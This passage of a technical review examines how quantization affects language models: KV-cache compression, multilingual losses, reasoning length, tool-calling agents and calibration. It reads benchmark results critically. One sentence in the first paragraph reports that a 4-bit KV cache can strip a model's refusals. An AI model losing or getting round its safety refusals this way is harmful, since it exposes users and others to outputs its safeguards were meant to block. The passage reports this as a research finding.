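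The rounding method matters as much as the number of bits. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) found that plain 4-bit rounding of the cache lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on a reading task by 31 points at 4K tokens and 44 points at 8K. The paper's own method stayed within 2 points of the original. As with weights, scaling data takes up extra space. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that KIVI's scaling data adds about 25% to the cache, so a "4-bit" cache takes about 5 bits per number. A 4-bit cache can also remove a model's refusals, though *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that this effect did not steadily worsen with input length up to 8K tokens.

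### Caches at about 2 bits

Easy tests can make very different caches look equally good. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) tested retrieval of one fact hidden in texts of 4K to 16K tokens, and every compressed cache scored 100%, as did the uncompressed one. Harder tests show differences between caches. Su and colleagues at Tencent compared their own method with four others on RULER, at 2.19 to 2.26 bits per number. The table shows accuracy in percent.

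| Cache | Qwen3-8B, 4K | 32K | 128K | Llama-3.1-8B, 4K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 72.1 | 95.7 | 89.5 | 76.4 |
| KIVI | 84.2 | 69.4 | 33.8 | 87.2 | 75.4 | 51.9 |
| QuaRot | 90.7 | 84.6 | 56.5 | 80.7 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| TurboQuant | 76.3 | 65.3 | 21.2 | 90.5 | 77.8 | 53.8 |
| OScaR | 89.6 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| D-Quant | 93.8 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 95.6 | 89.1 | 74.7 |

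On Qwen, KIVI scores 10 points below the uncompressed cache at 4K tokens and 38 points below it at 128K. D-Quant stays within about 3 points of the uncompressed cache at all six lengths tested. It gives common numbers shorter codes, which makes room for eight levels for keys and six for values, compared with four in ordinary 2-bit rounding. The best older method depends on the model, since QuaRot beats TurboQuant on Qwen but loses to it on Llama.

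Not every recent method performs this well. The 2-bit cache in *WUSH-KV* (2026) stayed close to the BF16 cache on Qwen3-8B at 4K and 8K tokens, but its score on RULER's retrieval tasks fell from 97.4% at 4K to 57.3% at 128K. Some of that fall would occur without compression.

### Tasks closer to real use

In the few direct comparisons, cache compression lowers scores less on more realistic tasks. Su and colleagues also ran LongBench-E, which includes question answering, summarising and coding. With KIVI, Qwen3-8B kept 93% of its original score on LongBench-E and 75% on RULER. A summary can still be good if it misses a few details, whereas a retrieval test may depend on a single identifier.

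In *UltraQuant* (2026), Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues at the chip maker AMD and two universities tested software agents with a 4-bit cache. They kept the cache for the first and last two attention layers in BF16. The agents worked over many turns on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, each a real software problem to fix. MiniMax M2.5 solved 62 tasks with a BF16 cache, 62 with FP8 and 59 with the 4-bit UltraQuant cache. Qwen3-235B solved 28, 21 and 24, respectively.

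The test is too small to measure such small differences reliably. Qwen did worse with the 8-bit cache than with the 4-bit one, probably because of noise. If 12% of MiniMax's tasks changed outcome between BF16 and UltraQuant, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and the data could not rule out a true loss of nearly 9 points. On RULER, the same 4-bit cache lowered MiniMax's score from 74.0 to 67.1, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 99.4 with and without compression.

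## Languages other than English

Developers test copies mostly in English, and a copy that does well in English can do much worse in other languages. Mekala and colleagues found this for some 4-bit copies on long inputs, and it also happens on short ones. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) found that a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-8B translated from English into French almost as well as the original but lost much of its ability to translate into Bengali.

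### Possible causes

One likely cause is the amount of training text in each language. Compressed models tend to lose rare facts first, and the same may be true of languages that were rare in their training text. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compared a 103-billion-weight model's losses in nine languages with the amount of text in each language in mC4, a public web collection. The amount of text accounted for 24% of the variation in losses with 8-bit weights and 63% with a crude form of 4-bit rounding. This is only a correlation across nine languages, and the paper used mC4 as a substitute for the model's real training data, which its developer has not published.

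Another possible cause is that GPTQ, AWQ and many GGUF quantizers usually calibrate on English text. Their rounding may therefore preserve performance in English while reducing it in other languages.

The probabilities of candidate words may also be closer together in a language the model handles less well, and compression most easily changes the model's output when the choice is close. However, none of the multilingual studies discussed here measured these gaps in probability by language. Researchers have directly tested only the effect of the calibration data, by changing its language and keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

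### Automatic scores and human ratings

Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere ran the first large study of quantized multilingual models. They tested Cohere's own Command R+ (103B), Command R (35B) and Aya 23 (35B and 8B), covering ten languages for the Command models and up to 23 for Aya. They made the main 4-bit versions of the Command models using GPTQ with 128 English calibration samples, and used NF4 for Aya.

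On automatic tests outside English, the 4-bit copy of Command R+ scored an average of 0.9% lower than the original, and the 4-bit copy of Command R scored 2.8% lower. Losses in school mathematics were larger, at 2.9% for Command R+ and 13.1% for Command R.

The team also asked fluent speakers to compare replies from Command R+ and its copies on 150 difficult prompts per language. The table shows the results for the 4-bit copy. A win rate of 50% would mean the speakers had no overall preference. The automatic tests differ slightly between languages.

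| Language | Change on automatic tests (%) | Copy's win rate (%) | Win rate relative to 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3 | 41.7 | −16.6 |
| Spanish | −0.5 | 47.7 | −4.6 |
| Japanese | −1.7 | 42.0 | −16.0 |
| Korean | −0.6 | 47.7 | −4.6 |
| English | −2.0 | 46.3 | −7.4 |

Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage. Their main example is Japanese, where scores fell 1.7% on automatic tests and 16.0% in human ratings. But the two percentages are on different scales. If every reply from a copy were very slightly worse and the speakers always noticed, the win rate would be zero and the "drop" 100%, even though quality had barely changed.

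The ratings are also noisy. With 150 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 points, so the Japanese result is only two standard errors below 50%. On an easier set of prompts, the speakers slightly preferred the copy's Japanese replies (51.3%). A copy with 8-bit weights, which lost only 0.2% on automatic tests, had win rates from 44.0% in Korean to 53.7% in Japanese on the difficult prompts.

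The 4-bit copy's average win rate in the four languages other than English was 44.8%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. People probably noticed a loss that mostly did not show in the automatic averages. In Japanese, part of the loss did show in one automatic test, mathematics, where the score fell from 63.0 to 58.0. The ratings are weaker evidence that English is less affected, because the English win rate was also below 50%.

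### The language of the calibration data

Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, made 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using the same total amount of calibration text in different languages. They measured the copies' perplexity (lower is better) in ten languages, seven of them African. The table shows some of the results for Llama with GPTQ.

| Copy | English | French | Chinese | Swahili | Hausa | Sesotho | Average of all ten |
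|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding, no calibration | 8.3 | 6.3 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 23.3 | 19.6 |
| GPTQ, English sample | 8.3 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| GPTQ, equal mix of ten languages | 8.2 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 18.1 |

GPTQ did worse than plain rounding in all nine other languages when calibrated on an English sample, but it beat plain rounding in all ten languages, including English, when calibrated on a mixed-language sample. This is good evidence that English calibration can cause uneven losses across languages.

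However, matching the sample to the user's language is not always enough. A sample machine-translated into Swahili gave worse results than the English one, even on Swahili text (9.6 against 8.7). Chimoto and colleagues attribute this to the translated sample producing a narrower range of activations than the test texts did.

AWQ was much less sensitive to the choice of sample. Its average perplexity stayed between 14.5 and 15.0, probably because the same few channels stood out in every language. Those averages are below the original model's 15.8, and in Zulu the AWQ copy scored 10.2 against the original's 13.4. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the original and the AWQ copies may have been tested under different conditions, which makes comparisons between AWQ copies safer than comparisons with the original.

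The benefit was also smaller on tasks than in perplexity. With GPTQ, switching from the English sample to the mixed one raised Llama's average on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, from 48.9% to 50.2%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on each score. On a test of logical inference, both copies scored 45.5%.

The evidence that calibration language matters for GGUF copies is weak. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, quantized Llama-3.3-70B to nominal sizes of 4, 3 and 2 bits with English, Norwegian or Malayalam calibration text. They found no significant differences on English or Norwegian questions after correcting for the number of comparisons. Their title is broader than this result supports, because they tested one large model on questions in only one language besides English.

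Marie and Fujita compared English and Bengali calibration text for GGUF copies of Llama-3.1-8B. For translation into Bengali, the Bengali text made no difference at 4 bits but raised the 2-bit copy's score from 44.9 to 48.0. For translation from Bengali at 2 bits, the paper's text reports a gain of 0.8 points, but its table shows a loss of the same size.

### Small models without calibration data

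English calibration data cannot fully explain why losses differ between languages, because they also differ in formats that use no calibration data. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, chose NF4 because it is one of these formats, and tested two small models from each of the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families in eight languages. The table shows the percentage scores of each original and its NF4 copy on MMLU-ProX Lite, a test with ten options per question.

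| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Chinese | 39.6 → 39.5 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 44.9 → 36.4 | 61.9 → 58.3 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Japanese | 49.2 → 44.2 | 59.0 → 53.2 | 34.9 → 27.4 | 59.0 → 55.1 |
| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
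| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
| Yoruba | 13.3 → 14.3 | 23.0 → 18.2 | 16.3 → 5.6 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

The losses in each language depend heavily on the model. In Arabic, Gemma 4 E4B lost 11.4 points and Qwen3.5-4B lost 2.7. Models did not always lose less in languages with plentiful training text. Gemma 4 E4B lost slightly more in English (4.3 points) than in Hindi (3.9). Soualhi reports that the larger models lost less on average, but that is true only of Qwen. Gemma 4 E4B lost an average of 5.9 points, while the smaller E2B lost 3.3.

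The second test, Global PIQA, covers everyday physical common sense and has two options per question. Some questions were written in each language and others were translated into it. In Swahili, Qwen3.5-4B lost 1 percentage point after quantization on the native questions and 11.65 on the translated ones. Soualhi suggests that quantization damages an internal route from other languages into English-centred reasoning, but did not test this. The published percentages fit a translated set of 103 questions, so the larger drop is a net loss of only 12 correct answers. The models' answers were also generated with some randomness.

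### When the original already scores near chance

When the original model scores low, a small drop in the copy's score can understate the loss because the score has little room to fall. On the ten-option test, the original Qwen3.5-4B scored 3.6% in Hindi, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it often failed to produce a valid option. Its quantized copy scored only 2.1 points lower, but this does not show that quantization preserved the model's ability in Hindi. In Russian, the Qwen3.5-2B copy fell from 23.6% to 7.5%. The copy's score is also below 10%, which suggests that part of the drop came from failures to answer in the required form, not necessarily from a loss of ability in Russian.

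Scores well above chance can mislead in the same way. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used English calibration data to make a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B. Thomas tested the copy on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%.

| Language | Original (%) | Copy (%) | Points lost | Share of lead over guessing kept (%) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.7 | 41.8 | 22.9 | 42 | 1.35 times |
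| Japanese | 52.1 | 30.7 | 21.4 | 21 | 3.04 times |
| Korean | 50.0 | 28.1 | 21.9 | 12 | 3.49 times |

The copy kept 42% of the original's margin above chance in English but only 12% in Korean, even though its score fell by the most points in English. Perplexity has no floor at chance level, so it shows the same order as these percentages.

Thomas then trained a small correction for each language on 256 text samples. The correction removed 75% of the rise in perplexity for Korean, but recovered only 28% of the lost accuracy on average across eight languages. Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from the extra training on web text, which could also help an unquantized model.

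### Translation by language, size and format

Marie and Fujita tested five Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights on translation between English and 55 languages, and reported detailed results for six of the languages. They scored the translations with COMET, a model trained to predict human judgements of translation quality. The table gives the change in COMET points for translation from English.

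| Copy | French | Japanese | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Q4_K_M | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Q2_K | −8.0 | −11.0 | −16.5 | −19.3 | −12.2 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Q4_K_M | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Q2_K | −1.6 | −2.0 | −6.1 | −16.2 | −17.3 | −4.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Q4_K_M | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
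| Llama-3.3-70B, NF4 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Q2_K | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −4.4 | −8.8 |

At 4 bits, the GGUF copies stayed within 2 points of their originals in this direction, apart from a 2.9-point loss in Malayalam for Llama-3.1-8B. Other formats did worse in some cases, even on the largest model. NF4 lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 0.8 points for translation from French into English, but by 6.2 points for Zulu into English. The 2-bit results depend even more on the method. AutoRound, which adjusts the rounding by training, cut Qwen3-8B's Japanese score from 85.7 to 47.0, while Q2_K cut it only to 83.7.

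COMET can give high scores to text that isn't a translation, and Marie and Fujita warn against comparing its scores across languages, so only large differences between columns are informative. The smallest model's Zulu score rose from 27.3 to 31.2 at 2 bits, but this almost certainly doesn't reflect better translation, because the original could barely translate into Zulu.

When translating from Bengali, the 4-bit GGUF copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.0, below both the 2-bit copy (70.2) and the original (72.2). Rounding error alone should not make the 4-bit copy worse than the more coarsely rounded 2-bit copy, so a fault in the 4-bit copy or its output is plausible.

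### Whether non-Latin scripts suffer most

Marchisio and colleagues conclude that quantization harms languages with non-Latin scripts most. With crude 4-bit rounding, Command R+ lost 1.9% in those languages and 0.7% in Latin-script ones. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of script from that of the amount of training text. The non-Latin-script languages were Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and three of these have the least text in the web corpus mC4 of the nine languages tested. The Latin-script ones were all widely used European languages.

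The gap narrows when the Latin-script group is more varied. On a reading test, the NF4 copy of Aya 23 35B lost an average of 5.7% in Latin-script languages other than English and 6.3% in languages with other scripts. The largest loss was in Vietnamese, which uses the Latin script, and the smallest was in Chinese. Human ratings of the main 4-bit Command R+ copy dropped by about the same amount in both groups, 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean.

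Quantized models often do badly in languages that use the Latin script but have little online text, which are the best test of whether script or lack of text explains the losses. In Soualhi's study, the four models lost an average of 7.4 points in Swahili, more than in any other language. Chimoto and colleagues found that GPTQ with English calibration raised Llama's perplexity by 73% in Hausa and 62% in Sesotho, compared with 29% in Chinese. In most of the GGUF translation tests, Japanese held up about as well as French.

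Quantizing a model to 8 bits does not necessarily cause a visible loss of performance in a language with a non-Latin script. Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that an 8-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-7B stayed within 0.6 points of the original on five Bengali tests. They also report a collapse in gpt-oss-20b's performance, but the copy they used appears to come from a different fine-tuned version, so quantization may not be the cause.

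A language's script is therefore a poor guide to whether a quantized or distilled model will get worse at it. A shortage of training text fits more of the results, but not all, and the same language can fare well in one model and badly in another. Showing that a copy matches its original in a particular language requires testing both in that language, on a task where the original scores well above chance.

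## Multi-step reasoning and the length of answers

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones, so one changed token can change the rest of the solution. For example, a model that has just worked out that x = 12 might give "So" a probability of 48% and "Wait" 46%. If rounding shifts a few points from "So" to "Wait", the quantized copy will more often recheck its work instead of stating the answer. The recheck may confirm 12 and only take extra time, or it may lead to a different number.

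Small errors can also add up. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the solution, a 5,000-token solution avoids such an error 95% of the time. If the chance rises to 1 in 10,000, it does so 61% of the time. These figures overstate the risk because models often correct their mistakes, but a multiple-choice question answered with one token has almost no such risk.

A quantized or distilled model can also reach the same answers as its original but use more tokens to do so. Users wait for every token and usually pay for it, so a claim that a reasoning model matches its original has to cover the length of its answers as well as their accuracy.

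### Accuracy at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Liu and colleagues quantized six R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. They evaluated the models on three mathematics tests (GSM8K, MATH-500 and 120 AIME problems), GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench. They recommend AWQ when only the weights are rounded, and FlatQuant when activations and the cache are rounded too. FlatQuant learns transformations that even out large values before rounding. The table gives the change in average score, in points, for these methods.

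| Model | BF16 score | W8A8KV8 | W4A16 | W3A16 | W4A4KV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −16.6 | −10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | +0.9 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −10.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.9 | −1.3 | −1.9 | −5.3 | −4.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.5 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.7 | −0.1 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −5.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.1 | +0.4 | −2.6 | −7.2 | −3.4 |
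| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | +0.2 | −1.6 | −5.2 | −0.8 |

The scores of the 8-bit copies changed by almost exactly zero on average, which supports the claim of no loss. The case for 4-bit weights is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Liu and colleagues judge each format by its best-scoring method, but four of the seven models still lost more than their limit of 1 point. With AWQ, all seven models lost points, 1.8 on average. Liu and colleagues class drops of 3 points or more as risky, and every 3-bit copy in the table dropped by at least that much.

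With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, FlatQuant lowered scores by 0.8 to 10.4 points, while MXFP4 lowered them by 12 to 60. Calibration data also made a large difference for GPTQ. A 3-bit GPTQ copy of the 1.5B model averaged 28.3% after calibration on Wikipedia text and 38.1% after calibration on the model's own written reasoning.

Quantized models lost more accuracy on harder problems. Liu and colleagues report losses up to four times as large as on easier problems, though some of their own results exceed that. The 3-bit AWQ copy of the 7B model lost 15.0 points on AIME, 4.8 on MATH-500 and 2.4 on GSM8K.

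### What 120 problems can resolve

Each of the 120 AIME problems is worth 0.83 points. If 20% of answers flip between two equally good models, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2 / 120), or about 4 points. The test can therefore detect a 15-point loss but not a loss of 1 or 2 points. QwQ's AIME score rose from 73.3 to 77.5 with one 4-bit cache, probably by luck.

Averaging five tests reduces the noise, but not enough to apply a 1-point limit to a single model. If 20% of answers flip on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench and 5% on the other two tests, the standard error of the average is about 1.2 points. The stronger evidence that 4-bit AWQ lowers accuracy is that scores fell for all seven models.

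These figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper, which does not give the number of runs behind each score. All its AIME scores are whole multiples of 1/120, which is consistent with each copy taking the test once. By contrast, Red Hat (2025) sampled 20 responses per question when it tested its own quantized R1-Distill models, because scores on such small tests vary a lot.

Liu and colleagues report that quantization hurts models trained by reinforcement learning more than distilled ones, but this conclusion looks fragile. With 3-bit AWQ, QwQ, which was trained by reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME, while the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 10. With 3-bit GPTQ the order reversed, as QwQ lost 0.8 points and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 4.2. One model of each kind is too few to settle the matter.

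### When answers get longer

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, measured both accuracy and length on five of the same models. The most extreme case was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 3-bit AWQ weights. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. A 3-bit GPTQ copy of the same model kept 71.6% accuracy with 6,800 tokens.

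The next table shows how unusual that case is. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and reasoning length in thousands of tokens, averaged over the five tests.

| Model | BF16 | GPTQ, 3-bit | AWQ, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.5 / 11.2 | 37.8 / 15.0 | 29.0 / 28.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.5 / 9.0 | 56.0 / 11.0 | 57.3 / 11.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.7 / 8.5 | 65.5 / 8.3 | 66.7 / 9.7 |
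| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.3 / 9.6 | 49.7 / 12.7 | 46.8 / 10.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 / 9.9 | 72.6 / 10.3 | 72.9 / 10.5 |

Across 28 combinations of model and method, the copies that lost the most accuracy also tended to show the largest increases in reasoning length, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.73. There were large exceptions, such as Llama-8B under AWQ, which lost 14.5 points while its reasoning grew by only 5%. A copy can therefore produce reasoning of nearly normal length and still be much less accurate.

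These results largely match those of Liu and colleagues. In both studies, output length stayed close to the original model's with 8-bit rounding or 4-bit weights, and it grew with 3-bit weights or with everything at 4 bits, most of all in the 1.5B model. The two abstracts seem to contradict each other because they cover different settings. Lotfi and colleagues describe the aggressive settings in theirs, while Liu and colleagues describe the mild ones and report no increase in output length. They kept that statement in their August 2025 revision, which is listed as a paper for the conference COLM.

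*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* divides the length of a quantized model's reasoning by the original's and finds that even mild quantization, to 4-bit weights, usually causes a small but measurable increase. The increase is much larger at 3 bits, and quantized models can use the extra tokens even on problems they get right.

### Speed per token and time per answer

Developers usually advertise the speed of a quantized model in tokens per second. For a user waiting for an answer, the relevant comparison is

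copy's time / original's time = length ratio / speed ratio

Suppose the original 1.5B model generates 50 tokens per second and its 3-bit copies generate 150. The original would finish its average answer of 5,200 tokens in 104 seconds. The AWQ copy's average answer is 4.5 times as long, at 23,400 tokens, so it would take 156 seconds, 50% longer than the original, despite generating tokens three times as fast. The GPTQ copy would finish in about 45 seconds.

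Wrong answers further increase the computation needed per correct answer. Dividing average length by accuracy gives the tokens generated per correct answer, about 6,100 for the original and 49,800 for the AWQ copy. Even at three times the speed, the copy takes 2.7 times as long to produce each correct answer.

Evaluators also set a maximum answer length, which can distort measurements of both accuracy and length. Liu and colleagues capped answers at 32,768 tokens. A solution cut off at the limit usually lacks a final answer, so the cap lowers measured accuracy as well as hiding part of the increase in length. Comparisons of length should therefore also report how many answers hit the limit.

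### Right answers that the copy abandons

To learn how the model used the extra tokens, Lotfi and colleagues then sorted the 1.5B model's wrong answers on MATH-500 into four kinds. They used GPT-5 as a judge after checking that it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They call an error "overthinking" if the model reached the right solution in its reasoning but did not give it as the final answer.

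The original made 72 errors on the 500 problems, and 19 of them (26%) were cases of overthinking. The 3-bit AWQ copy made 265 errors, and 139 of them (52%) were cases of overthinking. FlatQuant, with everything at 4 bits, raised the number of overthinking errors from 19 to 64.

The AWQ copy may also have lost some mathematical ability. Overthinking accounts for 120 of its 193 additional errors, or 62%, and the other 73 were mistakes of logic, arithmetic or format. If every abandoned answer had counted as correct, the copy would have scored 74.8% and the original 89.4%. A chain of 23,400 tokens also has room for more candidate answers than one of 5,200, so some of the correct ones may have appeared by chance.

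### Why words such as "wait" matter

Lotfi and colleagues gave both models the same partial solutions and computed the KL divergence between them at every position to find where the copy departs from its original. They then averaged these values by the word the copy chose at each position. Divergence was highest at words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", which often open a new line of reasoning, and lowest at mathematical symbols and formatting.

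The pattern arises because rounding has the most influence where the original model is uncertain and the solution can branch. Divergence had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the entropy of the original's next-token probabilities, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. After a plus sign there may be only one sensible next digit, but at the end of a step the model could continue, check or start again. Hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens at uncertain positions as at confident ones.

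A high KL divergence shows that the probabilities changed but not whether "wait" became more likely, so the researchers also suppressed hesitation words directly. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the raw scores of 50 such words before the software picked each token. A penalty of 1 divides a word's odds by about 2.7. On the 1.5B model, penalties from 0.5 to 4 shortened reasoning by an average of 12–23% across six quantization settings and the five tests, while average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

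Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect, but penalising the low-divergence mathematical tokens lengthened reasoning by up to 41% and cut accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Making the hesitation words more likely lengthened reasoning by up to 445%. These tests are good evidence that hesitation words control reasoning length.

Even with the penalty, however, the quantized models do not match their originals. With the best setting, the 3-bit AWQ copy scored 61.2% on MATH-500 using 12,900 tokens, while the original scored 85.6% using 5,200. Across all five models and the harshest quantization settings, the penalty shortened reasoning by 4% to 28%. Lotfi and colleagues chose the best penalty for each of those settings from the test results, which inflates the figures. The penalty also shortened the unquantized models' reasoning by 6–10% and slightly raised their accuracy, so it is better described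 as a general remedy for overthinking than as a repair of quantization damage.

*ReQAT*, which presents a training method for 4-bit floating-point models, instead attributes failures to digits and operators, where the original model is nearly certain and a rare wrong choice spoils the steps that follow. Both accounts may be right. *ReQAT* concerns models with weights, activations and cache all in 4-bit floating point, whereas the KL analysis used 3-bit weights. Average divergence can also miss these rare errors. If the chance of a wrong digit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the expected number of wrong digits in 1,000 rises from one to five.

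### Newer models on mathematics and code

The R1-Distill models date from January 2025. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two newer open models with both BF16 and 4-bit AWQ weights. Their results allow a comparison of the two precisions, although that was not the study's aim. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition. All scores are in percent.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B, BF16 | 4-bit | Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B, BF16 | 4-bit |
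|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 87.7 | 82.9 | 68.3 | 59.8 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 74.2 | 71.8 | 45.1 | 41.9 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| GPQA | 80.8 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 66.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 85.3 | 85.2 | 54.5 | 52.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 80.6 | 79.3 | 61.5 | 59.0 |

The older pattern persists. Average scores fall by 1 to 3 points, and both Qwen and Kimi lose the most on AIME. Coding accuracy hardly changes for Qwen and falls by 1.7 points for Kimi. The researchers report sampling 64 answers per AIME problem, so the AIME scores vary less than scores from single runs would.

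Unlike the R1-Distill models, both models keep a recurrent state in most of their layers instead of a growing key-value cache. This state is a fixed-size summary of the text so far, and the model updates it at every token. If the software stores the state in low precision, it rounds it at every update, and the errors carry over from one token to the next.

Tests with short answers can show almost none of the damage from rounding the state. Plain 8-bit rounding lowered Qwen3.8-27B's MMLU score only from 82.3% to 82.2%, but it lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 85.3% to 72.2%. At 4 bits, Kimi wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved none. The paper's method, at about 6 bits, kept Qwen's average at 80.6% and its answers close to their original length. Calling such a model "8-bit" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies whether that includes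 the state.

### Agents that call tools

An agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, such as a database search or a program that runs code. When a call fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again. Retries can keep the final score steady even when the agent makes many more mistakes.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, demonstrated this on τ²-bench, where an agent resolves requests from a simulated customer. They ran six Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models on telecom support and four of those on retail, with about 456 conversations for each pairing of model and task at each precision. None of the ten pairings showed a significant change in score at 4 bits. The researchers could show equivalence for seven, but only within a wide margin of 7.5 points.

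Gemma-4-31B's score on telecom fell from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. It also made more calls per conversation, 9.4 instead of 7.3, so the number of these errors grew from 649 to 1,646. Only 0.18% of these errors named a tool that the original had never wrongly called.

The copy's score stayed close to the original's because the benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap widened from 1.3 to 16.7 points. A company that hands the customer to a person after two errors would notice the difference immediately, while one that lets the agent retry freely might see no difference in outcomes but would pay for the additional calls.

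Not every model showed this damage. Qwen3.6-27B almost never called a missing tool, either before quantization (0.38% of calls) or after (0.47%). Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization amplifies a weakness the original already has, but Gemma-4-26B-A4B started at 19.3%, nearly the same rate as its larger relative, and rose only to 23.1%, which was not a significant change. With 8-bit weights, the rate did not change significantly for any telecom model.

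Quantization can also change how coding agents work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four older coding models on 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them run their programs up to five times before submitting. No 4-bit copy did statistically significantly worse than its original after correction for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence of parity, because the originals solved only 5–14% of the problems. The AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 10.7%, nearly a quarter fewer than the original's 13.9%.

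The changes in method were clearer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. Its AWQ copy solved almost as many, 25, all after running code. Devstral-Small tried to use the tool less often after GPTQ quantization, on 21% of problems rather than 42%. Its failures also shifted from crashes towards wrong answers, which are more likely than crashes to go unnoticed, and programs that ran too slowly.

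## Confidence calibration

A wrong answer does less harm if the model reports low confidence in it. Some applications, for example, show only answers with at least 90% confidence and pass the rest to a person or a larger model. This works only if the model has good confidence calibration, meaning that its answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. (The calibration data used in quantization is unrelated.) A quantized or distilled copy can match its original's accuracy and still report confidence that is too high or too low.

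A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its answer (computed confidence) or a figure it writes in its reply, such as "Confidence: 0.85" (stated confidence). The quantization studies below all measure computed confidence, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence:

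ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

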